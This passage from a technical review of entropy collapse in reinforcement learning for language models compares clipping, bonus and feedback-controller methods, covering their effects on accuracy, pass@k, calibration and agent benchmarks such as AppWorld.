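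Verma concludes that clip-higher is useful but insufficient, and favours Clip-Cov because it kept entropy in a healthy range. The v4 run shows that entropy can look stable for a few hundred steps under clip-higher and still collapse later, so a short test may make the method seem successful.

The sequence is weaker evidence for Clip-Cov than it looks, because v5 changed more than one thing. It kept a raised upper limit, and the book's summary of the runs also lists a new reward for v5 that ties the credit for good search behaviour to getting the answer right. The book also mentions a version without Clip-Cov in which entropy did not collapse but accuracy fluctuated. The reward or another setting may therefore have done much to maintain entropy in v5, although Clip-Cov could still have made accuracy steadier.

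The evidence is also incomplete. The entropy curves interpolate between a few measured values, and the book's two summaries of v3 disagree on whether the pressure towards collapse returned or entropy exploded more slowly than in v2. Clip-Cov has no entropy target and removes at most 0.02% of tokens, however far entropy has moved. It therefore differs from the feedback controller Verma compares it to, and from methods that adjust their strength to a target.

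The author cautions that early accuracy tests used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of around 16 percentage points. Between steps 500 and 750, v5 gained 8.4 points on the Natural Questions dataset and 5.6 on TriviaQA. With 36 questions in each set, those gains are three and two more correct answers, respectively.

The agent scored lower in larger tests. Its TriviaQA score fell from 66.7% to 55.6% in one 500-question test and to 44.0% in another. Its average over all datasets was 30.8% in one and about 23.1% in the other, and Verma does not resolve this conflict. The book still ranks v5 as the best version in both.

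Clip-Cov did not prevent every failure either. A follow-up run that changed the number of search turns during training did well at first, but its response length later collapsed, whereas the 7B model's responses grew until they hit the limit. Response length therefore needs to be monitored separately for both collapse and growth.

For agents, the number of turns may give an earlier warning than the reward. In four other runs, Verma saw the agent's turn count become erratic about 15 steps before its reward fell. The book suggests saving a checkpoint and stepping in once the turn count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. That threshold is a rule of thumb from one project. The four runs also used a different training method, which normalised each part of the reward separately, so the 15-step lead may not apply elsewhere.

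## Can entropy be held at a chosen level?

An entropy bonus, clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov all tend to raise entropy, but with fixed settings none has a target value. Where entropy settles depends on the model, the data and the number of updates per batch. A feedback controller measures entropy at each step and adjusts the strength of the method to move entropy towards a target. Since May 2025, researchers have built controllers that adjust the bonus, the clipping limits or the weights of individual tokens.

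Measuring entropy takes little extra computation. Training already computes the log-probability of each sampled token, and the negative of that value equals, on average, the entropy at the token's position.

### A bonus with an adjustable coefficient

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, gives a simple rule for the bonus. At step $k$, let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the measured entropy, $\mathcal{H}^*$ the target and $c_k$ a running coefficient that starts at zero. The coefficient actually applied is

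$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k \le \mathcal{H}^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k < \mathcal{H}^* \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } \mathcal{H}_k > \mathcal{H}^*.\end{cases}$$

The Skywork engineers set the target to 0.2 nats and the step $\Delta$ to 0.005. With some made-up entropies, the rule works like this:

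| Step | Entropy | Running coefficient | Coefficient applied | Next running coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 0.19 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The bonus grows while entropy is below the target and disappears once entropy passes it. The rule therefore sets a floor for entropy. If entropy rises for some other reason, such as a loose clip, nothing lowers it again.

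Under the rule as printed, the running coefficient can go below zero, as in step 1, and the bonus then lowers entropy when it should raise it. One such step is harmless, but a run that spent its first 60 steps above the target would reach a coefficient of −0.3 and need 60 steps below the target to get back to zero. Implementations can avoid this by stopping the coefficient at zero.

The step of 0.005 is also coarse. It equals the larger of the two fixed coefficients that Gu and colleagues chose, so after a few training steps below the target, the bonus is several times as strong as theirs. Entropy is therefore likely to oscillate somewhat. When Jin and colleagues used the same rule with a target of 0.37 nats, entropy dropped sharply, then climbed and fluctuated around the target. In the main Skywork run, which trained a 7B mathematics model, entropy generally stayed at or above 0.2 nats through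 all stages of training.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* compares adaptive and constant coefficients for its entropy bonus on likely tokens. With the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training, and responses grew longer with repeated reasoning. The adaptive coefficient prevented both problems, but test scores were similar for the two.

### Moving the clipping limits

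Petrenko and colleagues apply the same idea to clip-higher in a method called ADAPO. The lower limit $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ stays at 0.2, the upper limit $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ starts at DAPO's 0.28, and the target is the model's entropy at the start of training. ADAPO multiplies $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ by 1.05 when entropy is below the target, up to a maximum of 0.32, and by 0.95 when entropy is above it, down to a minimum of 0.2. Starting from 0.28, the limit reaches its maximum after three consecutive increases or its minimum after seven consecutive decreases.

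Unlike the Skywork rule, ADAPO's rule can push entropy up or down, but only within a narrow range. The tightest clip it can apply is the ordinary symmetric one, so if entropy still rises under that clip, ADAPO can't restrain it further.

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) adjust both clip limits to control how much of the loss comes from rewarded tokens, rather than to control entropy. They found that penalised tokens dominate the loss, because wrong responses tend to be longer and, early in training, more numerous. Before each update, BAPO starts with limits of 0.6 and 1.2 on the probability ratio. If rewarded tokens supply less than 40% of the loss, it raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05 as far as 3.0, and then the lower limit in steps of 0.02 as far as 0.9, stopping once the share reaches 40%.

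Both adjustments tend to raise entropy. Entropy was stable in the BAPO runs, but BAPO has no entropy target, and the same 40% share could correspond to different entropies on different data.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, make the limits depend on the token's current probability $p$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}(p) = 0.5 - 0.25p, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}}(p) = 0.3 - 0.13p.$$

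The flexible upper limit gives rare tokens more room to rise than clip-higher does, but treats common tokens much the same. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 keeps its gradient until it reaches 0.015, compared with 0.0128 under clip-higher, while a token that starts at 0.7 can rise to about 0.89 under either. The flexible lower limit lets penalties push rare tokens further down, which lowers entropy.

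Switching between the two can raise or lower entropy, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing it. Their increase-then-decrease schedule starts with the flexible upper limit, tightens it to 0.2 by the middle of training, then gradually introduces the flexible lower limit. A decrease-increase-decrease schedule starts with the ordinary clip, introduces the flexible upper limit over the first half of training and adds the lower one over the second. Both schedules change the limits according to training progress, regardless of the measured entropy.

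Only the third, oscillatory decay, uses feedback. It switches to raising entropy when entropy falls to a floor, set at a fifth of its starting value, and to lowering it when entropy exceeds a ceiling. The ceiling falls linearly from the starting value to the floor during training. For a model that starts at 0.37 nats, the floor is 0.07 and the ceiling halfway through training is 0.22.

When the researchers replaced the flexible limits with plain clip-higher and a counterpart that loosens the lower limit for every token, entropy didn't follow the schedules and still collapsed. They attribute this to using the same limits for every token, but how far the limits are loosened may matter as much. If the plain version used DAPO's 0.28, a rare token's probability could rise by only 28% before the token lost its gradient, compared with about 50% under the flexible limit.

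Like clip-higher, all of these clip-based controllers have no effect in recipes with one update per batch.

### Changing the weight of rewarded tokens

Training on rewards alone collapsed entropy and training on penalties alone raised it, so Jin and colleagues control entropy by adjusting the balance between the two. Their positive-advantage reweighting multiplies the loss of every rewarded token by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0, falls by 0.05 after each step with entropy below 0.2 nats, and rises by 0.05 after every other step, so rewards take at least 20 steps to count in full.

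This can correct entropy that is too high or too low, as long as ordinary GRPO lowers entropy, which it did in their setting. Jin and colleagues point to a related method in the long-context model QwenLong-L1.5, which instead drops the gradients of penalised responses depending on entropy.

REPO-R, the variant of REPO-D that Petrenko and colleagues used in their benchmarks, changes advantages token by token:

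$$A_{\text{REPO-R}}(a) = A(a) - \zeta\,|A(a)|\,\log\pi(a).$$

With $\zeta = 0.05$, the largest allowed value, an advantage of 1.73 becomes 1.76 for a token with a probability of 0.7 and 2.13 for one with a probability of 0.01. An advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.57 for the more probable token and −0.45 for the less probable one. The derivation uses the centred log-probability, but the code uses the raw one to save computation. At a position with an entropy of 0.37 nats, the two versions differ by less than 2% of the advantage.

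The controller doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above that value. If $\zeta$ falls below 0.0001, its sign flips, and the method then favours common tokens. It takes 18 adjustments to go from the strongest upward push on entropy to the strongest downward push.

### Extra correct answers at another temperature

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, leave the GRPO update alone and add a small number of correct responses to each batch. They sample these at a temperature that depends on how far entropy is from its target:

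$$T = \text{clip}\big(1 + \mathcal{H}^* - \mathcal{H},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\big).$$

With the default target of 0.5 nats, an entropy of 0.35 sets the temperature to 1.15, and an entropy of 0.3 or less sets it to the maximum of 1.2. The update then treats the extra responses as if the model had generated them at a temperature of 1.

Entropy changes because tokens are sampled at temperature $T$ but the update uses their probabilities at temperature 1. If every sampled token earns the same reward, the average push on a token's logit is its probability at temperature $T$ minus its probability at temperature 1. For example, a temperature of 1.2 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.84 and 0.16, so the average update raises the rare token's logit and lowers the common one's. At a temperature of 1, the average push is zero. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the mismatch, they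 could no longer control entropy this way.

For wrong responses, the rule has the opposite effect and pushes entropy further from the chosen level. If entropy is too high, the rule lowers the temperature, and penalising low-temperature samples raises entropy further. In a test that added only wrong responses, entropy rose from 0.49 nats at step 50 to 7.2 at step 250.

The same reasoning suggests that SCOPE-RL should settle below its target entropy. At the target, the temperature is 1 and the extra responses no longer counteract GRPO, which keeps lowering entropy. In a run with the temperature fixed at 1, entropy collapsed to 0.018 nats. The two effects can therefore balance only below the target. In the training run that Wang and colleagues analysed, average entropy was 0.31 nats in the first epoch and between 0.40 and 0.43 in the next three. The Skywork rule doesn't have this offset because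 its coefficient keeps growing until entropy reaches the target.

### How closely do they hold the target?

In the runs by Jin and colleagues, the adaptive bonus ended very close to a target of 0.2 nats but well below a target of 0.37. Positive-advantage reweighting ended at 0.187 with a target of 0.2. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov also ended near 0.2 without having a target, so a final value close to the target is weak evidence of control. The entropy curve over the whole run is more informative, and Jin and colleagues' plots do show entropy returning to the target after moving away.

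Petrenko and colleagues provide a harder test, with two models and two kinds of task. The target was always the starting entropy, so a perfect controller would score zero in this table. It gives the change in entropy at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | AppWorld, 8B | AppWorld, 32B | AIME, 8B | AIME, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −64% | −57% | −47% | +40% |
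| DAPO | +40% | +298% | +158% | +519% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | −6% | +27% | not tested | not tested |
| REPO-R | −9% | +7% | +91% | +117% |
| ADAPO | −2% | +102% | +93% | +198% |

ADAPO reduced DAPO's drift in every setting, but in three of the four it left entropy at about two to three times the target. For the 32B model on AIME, the narrow range may be the reason, since entropy also rose under GRPO's symmetric clip. The range can't explain the other two cases, where the symmetric clip lowered entropy. The AIME models reached their best scores very early in training, possibly before the controllers had time to correct the overshoot. REPO-R kept entropy close to the target on AppWorld but missed it by a wide margin on AIME.

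### Accuracy and cost

Each row of the next table compares a controller with a baseline from the same study. Benchmarks and sample counts differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Controller | Model | Baseline | Baseline score (%) | Score with control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 45.0 | 45.7 |
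| Oscillatory decay | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| SCOPE-RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 51.6 | 54.8 |
| BAPO | BP-Math-7B | GRPO | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| REPO-R | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| ADAPO | Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 37.5 | 38.5 |

Every controller beat its baseline, but all the rows except the adaptive bonus come from papers that introduce the method. The gaps were smaller or reversed in other tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, oscillatory decay averaged 48.4%, against 47.8% for clip-higher and 46.7% for GRPO. On AIME with the 32B model, REPO-R scored 1.5 points below GRPO, although both ADAPO and REPO-R beat their baselines on the agent tasks. Positive-advantage reweighting barely changed Llama's accuracy.

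SCOPE-RL reports the most careful of these comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds per method and gave every method the same number of sampled responses. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, SCOPE-RL scored 33.2%, GRPO 31.3%, and KL-Cov and DAPO 31.0% each.

The controllers replace one hard-to-choose number with several others. The adaptive bonus and positive-advantage reweighting need only a target and a step size. BAPO needs seven numbers: the share, the minimum and maximum of each limit, and the two step sizes. Xi and colleagues present BAPO as a way to avoid complex manual tuning, and they got good results without finely tuning these numbers. Chen and colleagues' schedules need a slope and an intercept for each limit, plus the point at which the phases change. Validation accuracy fell when they moved that point from halfway through the run to 30%, 40% or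 60%.

Most of the controllers add little computation. Oscillatory decay took 5% longer than GRPO on one 7B model and 2% longer on the other. The adaptive bonus still needs the extra memory that an exact bonus does. SCOPE-RL has to generate extra responses and discard the wrong ones. It keeps 64, which is less than 2% of a batch of 4,096, but at a success rate of 30% it must sample about 213 to get them, or 5% of the batch. At a success rate of 2%, it would need to sample 3,200. Wang and colleagues recommend training data on which the model starts with a success rate above roughly 30%, so the method is a poor fit for very hard problems.

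### What should the target be?

ADAPO and REPO-R use the model's starting entropy as their target, which needs no search and adapts to the task. According to Petrenko and colleagues' figures, Qwen3-32B started at about 0.14 nats on AIME and 0.51 on AppWorld. Skywork's target of 0.2 would force entropy up on AIME and allow it to fall by 60% on AppWorld.

The meaning of a fixed entropy target also depends on the sampling temperature if the trainer measures entropy after applying the temperature. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1 has 0.37 nats of entropy, but only 0.15 at a temperature of 0.6. In Skywork's experiments, runs sampled at 0.6 either began with very low entropy or lost nearly all of it within about 100 steps.

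There is no strong reason to think that the starting entropy, though convenient, is the best level throughout training. A model that learns which of two methods works should become more certain about that choice. Chen and colleagues therefore lower the ceiling over time, and their increase-then-decrease schedule is based on the assumption that exploration is most useful early on.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four entropy targets. The average score over seven benchmarks was 53.0% with a target of 0.25 nats, 54.8% with 0.5, 53.5% with 0.75 and 53.1% with 1.0. They conclude that a moderate level is best, but each target had one training run, and more than half of the 1.8-point lead of 0.5 over 0.25 comes from AIME 2025, where the difference is about two of 30 problems. All four targets beat GRPO's 51.6%, which is a more solid finding and suggests that the exact value may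 not matter much within this range.

### Does it matter how entropy is controlled?

Jin and colleagues' methods did not score more alike when they reached the same entropy, although they should have if entropy itself determined accuracy. The four models that ended near 0.2 nats differed by up to 2.6 points in mean@64 and 3.7 in pass@64. The spread in mean@64 is as wide as the one among methods run at very different entropies. Noise between runs could account for much of these differences.

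Average entropy also doesn't show where the uncertainty is. An average of 0.2 nats could come from a real choice with 1 nat of entropy at one position in five, or from a little noise at every position. Gu and colleagues' bonus raised entropy without reducing the share of prompts on which every response failed. With SCOPE-RL, that share fell from 42% to 32% over four epochs, compared with a drop from 41% to 40% under GRPO. The baselines differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but it is consistent with the idea that rewarding unusual correct answers is a more useful way to raise entropy than rewarding uncertainty itself.

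Feedback seems to matter less for accuracy than the choice of what to adjust. Chen and colleagues' increase-then-decrease schedule, which does not respond to measured entropy, scored 1.0 point higher than their feedback version with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.5 points higher with Microsoft's Phi-4-14B, but about 1 point lower with Qwen2.5-7B. Feedback does protect against the drift and runaway growth that ruin some runs, and it reduces the number of trial runs needed to find a coefficient that works.

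## Does preserving entropy make a better model?

Before proposing Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, Cui and colleagues fitted a formula that links a model's validation accuracy $R$ to its policy entropy $\mathcal{H}$:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b.$$

They estimated the coefficients $a$ and $b$ for base models they had trained on mathematics or code without any measure to preserve entropy. The fit was close enough to predict a run's later accuracy from its early steps. Because $a$ is positive, accuracy rises only as entropy falls, and it cannot exceed $b - a$, its value at zero entropy. On this reading, a model gains accuracy by losing entropy, and it can't improve further once its entropy is gone. A model that starts at 0.37 nats has made 96% of its possible gain by the time its entropy reaches 0.018.

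Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth formula can connect them even if something else, such as the model learning which methods work, causes both changes. A close fit therefore does not show that losing entropy caused the accuracy gain. An experiment can test this by keeping entropy high and measuring whether accuracy still rises.

### Accuracy without the loss of entropy

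Jin and colleagues used an adaptive entropy bonus to keep entropy near that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. On AIME 2024, mean@64 kept rising while entropy fluctuated around this target. Under plain GRPO, the score rose sharply, levelled off early and stayed lower. The final scores were 34.0% with the bonus and 31.4% without it, a gap of less than one problem, so the run is better evidence that accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy than that the bonus improves accuracy.

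Their other runs allow a rough check of the formula. The model had an entropy of 0.366 nats and an average score of 20.4% over five mathematics benchmarks before training, and 0.018 nats and 45.0% after GRPO with four updates per batch. The curve through these two points has $a = 58.1$ and $b = 104.1$, with a ceiling of 46.0%. It gives these predictions for three other runs:

| Training method | Final entropy | Mean@64 from the curve (%) | Actual mean@64 (%) |
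|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 25.0 | 45.4 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 4.6 | 44.0 |

The check is crude, since it rests on two data points and pairs the entropy at the end of training with the score of the best checkpoint. But errors of 20 and 39 points are too large for that to explain. The bonus and clip-higher runs lie outside what Cui and colleagues fitted, because both preserve entropy. The GRPO run with one update does nothing to preserve entropy, and it also scored more than five points above its prediction. How much accuracy a model gains for a given loss of entropy therefore seems to depend on the training recipe.

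The predicted ceiling on accuracy held up better than the predicted exchange rate between entropy and accuracy. None of the 19 models that Jin and colleagues trained for their main comparison scored above 45.7%, however much entropy it kept. Preserving entropy did little harm to accuracy in these runs, but it also did little to raise accuracy beyond what plain GRPO could reach. The main evidence that a method can exceed the ceiling comes from the 32B results of Cui and colleagues, where KL-Cov finished 6.4 points above GRPO.

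### Correlations that depend on the task

If entropy were a good proxy for quality, models with more of it should score consistently higher or consistently lower. Jin and colleagues computed rank correlations between the entropy of their trained models and their scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen, mean@64 | Qwen, pass@64 | Llama, mean@64 | Llama, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
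| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.83 | 0.46 |

For the Qwen model, entropy had little correlation with mean accuracy in mathematics and a moderate positive correlation with pass@64. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, models with higher entropy had clearly lower mean accuracy. On IF-Eval, an instruction-following test, they had higher mean accuracy and somewhat lower pass@64, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

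The Llama columns don't repeat the Qwen pattern, but they are weak evidence because they appear to cover only six models. Six of their seven mean@64 coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as rank correlations across six models would be without ties, and a tie between two scores would explain the seventh. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. One of the 14 Llama coefficients does, and that could well be chance.

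The LiveCodeBench result for Qwen is much firmer. The rank correlation across the 19 models from the main comparison is −0.86, close to the published −0.89. All 19 trained only on mathematics and answered the test questions at a sampling temperature of 1. One possible explanation is that stray tokens do more harm in code. A mathematical argument can still reach the right answer after an odd word or a false start, but a single wrong character can stop a program from running. If so, sampling at a lower temperature would recover part of the lost accuracy, and the correlation would reflect the sampling temperature more than what the models had learned.

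Changing the training data instead of the algorithm also separates entropy from accuracy. Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen model with GRPO, one update per batch, on the full set of about 17,000 problems and on two subsets of 616. One subset came from the nine largest clusters of similar problems, and the other was random:

| Training problems | Final entropy | Mean@64 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
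| About 17,000 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| 616 from nine clusters | 0.024 | 45.1 | 69.6 |
| 616 at random | 0.029 | 41.2 | 71.8 |

Training on either of the two small subsets left the model with almost the same low entropy, but the mean scores differed by 3.9 points, and one subset led to a higher mean score than the full dataset. Pass@64 was lower with both subsets.

### More solutions or more varied samples?

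The clearest benefit of entropy is in pass@k. Park and colleagues found that entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 across their 15 combinations of clipping limits, by four different measures. None of those measures showed a clear monotonic link between entropy and mean@32. They saw a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the settings that kept more entropy improved pass@8 and left mean@8 about the same.

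Pass@k can rise without the model learning anything new. Suppose a model can use two methods and faces two problems, each of which only one of the methods solves. If it always uses the first method, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second, so its mean accuracy and pass@32 are both 50%. If it instead uses the first method 90% of the time, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and the second in 10%, so its mean accuracy is still 50%. But its pass@32 rises to 98%, because 32 attempts at the second problem will almost always include the second method at least once.

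A higher sampling temperature might bring back a solution method that a model with collapsed entropy rarely uses. Park et al. and Jin et al. tested their models at a temperature of 1, so their results can't distinguish a model that can no longer produce a method from one that is just less likely to use it. A simple test would be to raise the collapsed model's temperature until its entropy matches that of a model whose entropy was preserved, then compare their pass@k.

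The value of a higher pass@k depends on how the model is used. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 32 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@32 is close to the accuracy that matters. For someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer, the relevant measure is mean accuracy. Pass@k also matters for further training, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model samples.

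### Overconfidence

Entropy collapse may also make a model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned a higher average log-probability per token to both its correct and incorrect responses. The average was higher for correct responses before training, but the gap was smaller afterward. They describe this as overconfidence and poorer calibration.

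They also varied the coefficient of a fixed entropy bonus. The problem and the entropy collapse were both worst at −0.001, which rewards low entropy, and lessened as the coefficient rose to 0 (no bonus), 0.001 and 0.002. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became more confident after training, though the gap was narrower.

Part of this result is true by definition. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, the average log-probability of its own tokens is minus its entropy, so this measure of confidence rises whenever entropy falls. The narrower gap between correct and incorrect responses is also partly forced, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. If a model averages −0.018 per token and half of its responses are correct, the incorrect ones can average no lower than −0.036, even if the correct ones average zero. A gap that small might still separate right answers from wrong ones well.

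The model's confidence is useful in practice if it helps someone pick out the answers that need checking. A better measure of this would be how often a correct response has a higher average log-probability than an incorrect one to the same problem, since this doesn't depend on the scale of the log-probabilities. The link between collapse and miscalibration is plausible, but the size of the gap alone doesn't establish it.

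### Which uncertainty disappears?

Yu and colleagues object to treating entropy as a single quantity at all. The number that training systems log averages over successful and failed responses:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{token}} = p\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are correct. Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.5. If training raises the success rate from 40% to 70% and changes nothing else, the average drops from 0.38 to 0.29 nats. Entropy has fallen by almost a quarter, but the correct responses are as varied as before.

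The example is realistic in one respect, because wrong responses had higher entropy than correct ones in all 12 of Yu and colleagues' models. Hard problems could have caused this difference, since they get more wrong responses, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison within the 40 to 57 problems per model that had at least eight correct and eight wrong responses. The difference remained in all 12 models and was statistically clear in 10.

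Even the entropy of correct responses mixes two things, the choice between methods and the choice of words. To isolate the methods, Yu and colleagues sampled responses to 200 fixed problems and grouped the correct ones whose reasoning was also valid by the main strategy they used. A model judged validity, and the researchers audited the grouping against human labels. They then computed the effective number of strategies,

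$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{\mathcal{H}(Z)},$$

where $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ is the entropy of the distribution over strategies. A model that uses three strategies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has 2.8 effective strategies. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the number falls to 1.5. The model has then retained 53% of its strategies by this measure, even though it still uses all three.

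The table shows retention alongside pass@64 on MATH500. EP-GRPO and GTPO are two further variants of GRPO:

| Training method | 3B, strategies retained (%) | 3B, pass@64 (%) | 7B, strategies retained (%) | 7B, pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.8 | 100 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 94.2 | 93.0 | 89.6 | 93.0 |
| DAPO | 91.1 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 92.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0 | 93.2 | 93.5 | not reported |
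| KL-Cov | 94.8 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| GTPO | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 89.6 |

Every method lost some variety, but in most cases too little to call a "collapse". Clip-Cov and KL-Cov retained more than GRPO at both model sizes. DAPO retained less, despite its clip-higher setting, so raising the upper clipping limit did not preserve strategies here.

The methods that retained more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B. If retention and pass@64 were unrelated, the two rankings of five methods would match by chance one time in 120. Yu and colleagues rightly call the association exploratory, because they trained each model only once, all the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the pass@64 scores at each size lie within 2.4 points of each other, apart from GTPO's.

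GTPO is the most instructive case because it drove entropy close to zero early in training. When each model gave only its most probable answer, the models trained with GTPO solved 61.0% of MATH500 at 3B and 71.0% at 7B, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. GTPO's pass@64 was 7.4 points lower than GRPO's at 3B and 3.4 points lower at 7B. Near-total entropy collapse therefore reduced accuracy slightly for a single answer and considerably more for repeated attempts, which fits the results of Park and colleagues.

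Retaining more strategies had no such link with single-answer accuracy. At 7B, DAPO retained fewer strategies than GRPO but solved 77.2% of MATH500, the most of any training method. This is consistent with one good strategy being enough for most problems.

### Agents that act over many steps

Mathematics may be a poor place to look for the benefits of exploration, since current models have already trained on a great deal of it. AppWorld is a harder test. Qwen3-32B had a lot to discover there, as it completed under 10% of the standard test tasks before training. In each task, the model writes Python code to operate simulated apps, reads the result and writes more code, for up to 30 turns in training and 50 in testing. Unit tests check whether it has left the apps in the right state.

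Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 90 AppWorld tasks, with three seeds per method. The comparison includes three methods that have not come up yet. RLOO measures each reward against the average of the other responses in the group and makes a single update on fresh samples, so clipping plays no part. LOOP uses the same advantages but trains on each batch twice, with symmetric clipping limits. GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The version of DAPO here is LOOP with an upper limit of 1.28. The scores are the average percentages of tasks completed on the standard test and on a harder one:

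| Training method | 8B, standard | 8B, hard | 32B, standard | 32B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 40 | 19 | 66 | 45 |
| GRPO | 46 | 21 | 67 | 46 |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 48 | 26 | 71 | 49 |
| REPO-R | 49 | 25 | 73 | 54 |
| DAPO | 51 | 28 | 73 | 52 |
| ADAPO | 53 | 30 | 78 | 58 |
| GSPO | 56 | 32 | 69 | 51 |
| RLOO | 53 | 32 | 77 | 61 |

DAPO and LOOP differ only in the upper clipping limit, so comparing them is the cleanest test of clip-higher on an agent. Clip-higher added 11 and 9 points on the two tests at 8B, and 7 points on each at 32B. These gains are 2.7 to 7 times the standard error of the difference, which is far stronger support for clip-higher than the mathematics benchmarks provide.

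The adaptive bonus also raised GRPO's scores by 2 to 5 points. DAPO scored 2 or 3 points higher than the bonus in every column, but each gap is less than twice its standard error, and the two methods also scale their advantages differently. The results were similar for Verma's search agent, another multi-turn case, where clip-higher delayed the collapse while a large fixed bonus turned the output into noise. However, neither study tried enough bonus settings to show that clip-higher is generally better for agents.

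More entropy did not always produce a better agent. On the 32B model, entropy stayed near its starting value with REPO-R, doubled with ADAPO and quadrupled with DAPO. ADAPO had the highest scores of the three, and DAPO matched REPO-R on the standard test.

RLOO, which used no clip-higher, entropy bonus or controller, did about as well as any of these methods. Its best checkpoint with the 32B model completed 79% of the standard tasks and 71% of the hard ones. Petrenko and colleagues report that this was the best result on AppWorld when they submitted the paper. Those scores come from one good run, and over three seeds RLOO averaged 77% and 61%. ADAPO did slightly better on the standard tasks, with an average of 78% and a best score of 82%.

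RLOO and LOOP compute advantages the same way, but RLOO doesn't reuse its samples, and it scored 11 to 16 points higher. Avoiding repeated updates therefore helped more than loosening the clip did. It also kept more entropy, though RLOO still lost 36% of its entropy at 32B, so a model can lose a moderate amount of entropy and still get the best score on the hard tasks.

RLOO needs fresh samples, so the hardware that trains the model has to wait for new responses before every update. The scores don't reflect this delay. Methods that tolerate slightly old samples can generate and train at the same time, which uses a large cluster much more efficiently. Petrenko and colleagues see their entropy controllers mainly as a way to get close to RLOO's accuracy without the delay.

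An experiment with an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, suggests that clip-higher helps only when entropy would otherwise collapse. This model completed nearly 40% of the standard tasks before training. LOOP's entropy did not collapse on it, and LOOP scored 75% on the standard test, compared with 74% for DAPO and 73% for ADAPO. RLOO's entropy did collapse this time, and it scored 72%, so changing the starting model can reverse which algorithm loses entropy.

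### When more entropy went with lower scores

On AIME, the same methods and models gave a different picture. For Qwen3-32B, the order of the scores is exactly the reverse of the order of the entropy changes:

| Training method | Change in entropy | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53 | 39 |
| GRPO | +40% | 51 | 36 |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49 | 35 |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46 | 34 |
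| DAPO | +519% | 43 | 31 |

With the 8B model, all five methods scored between 43% and 47% on AIME 2024 and between 32% and 34% on AIME 2025, so entropy made no visible difference.

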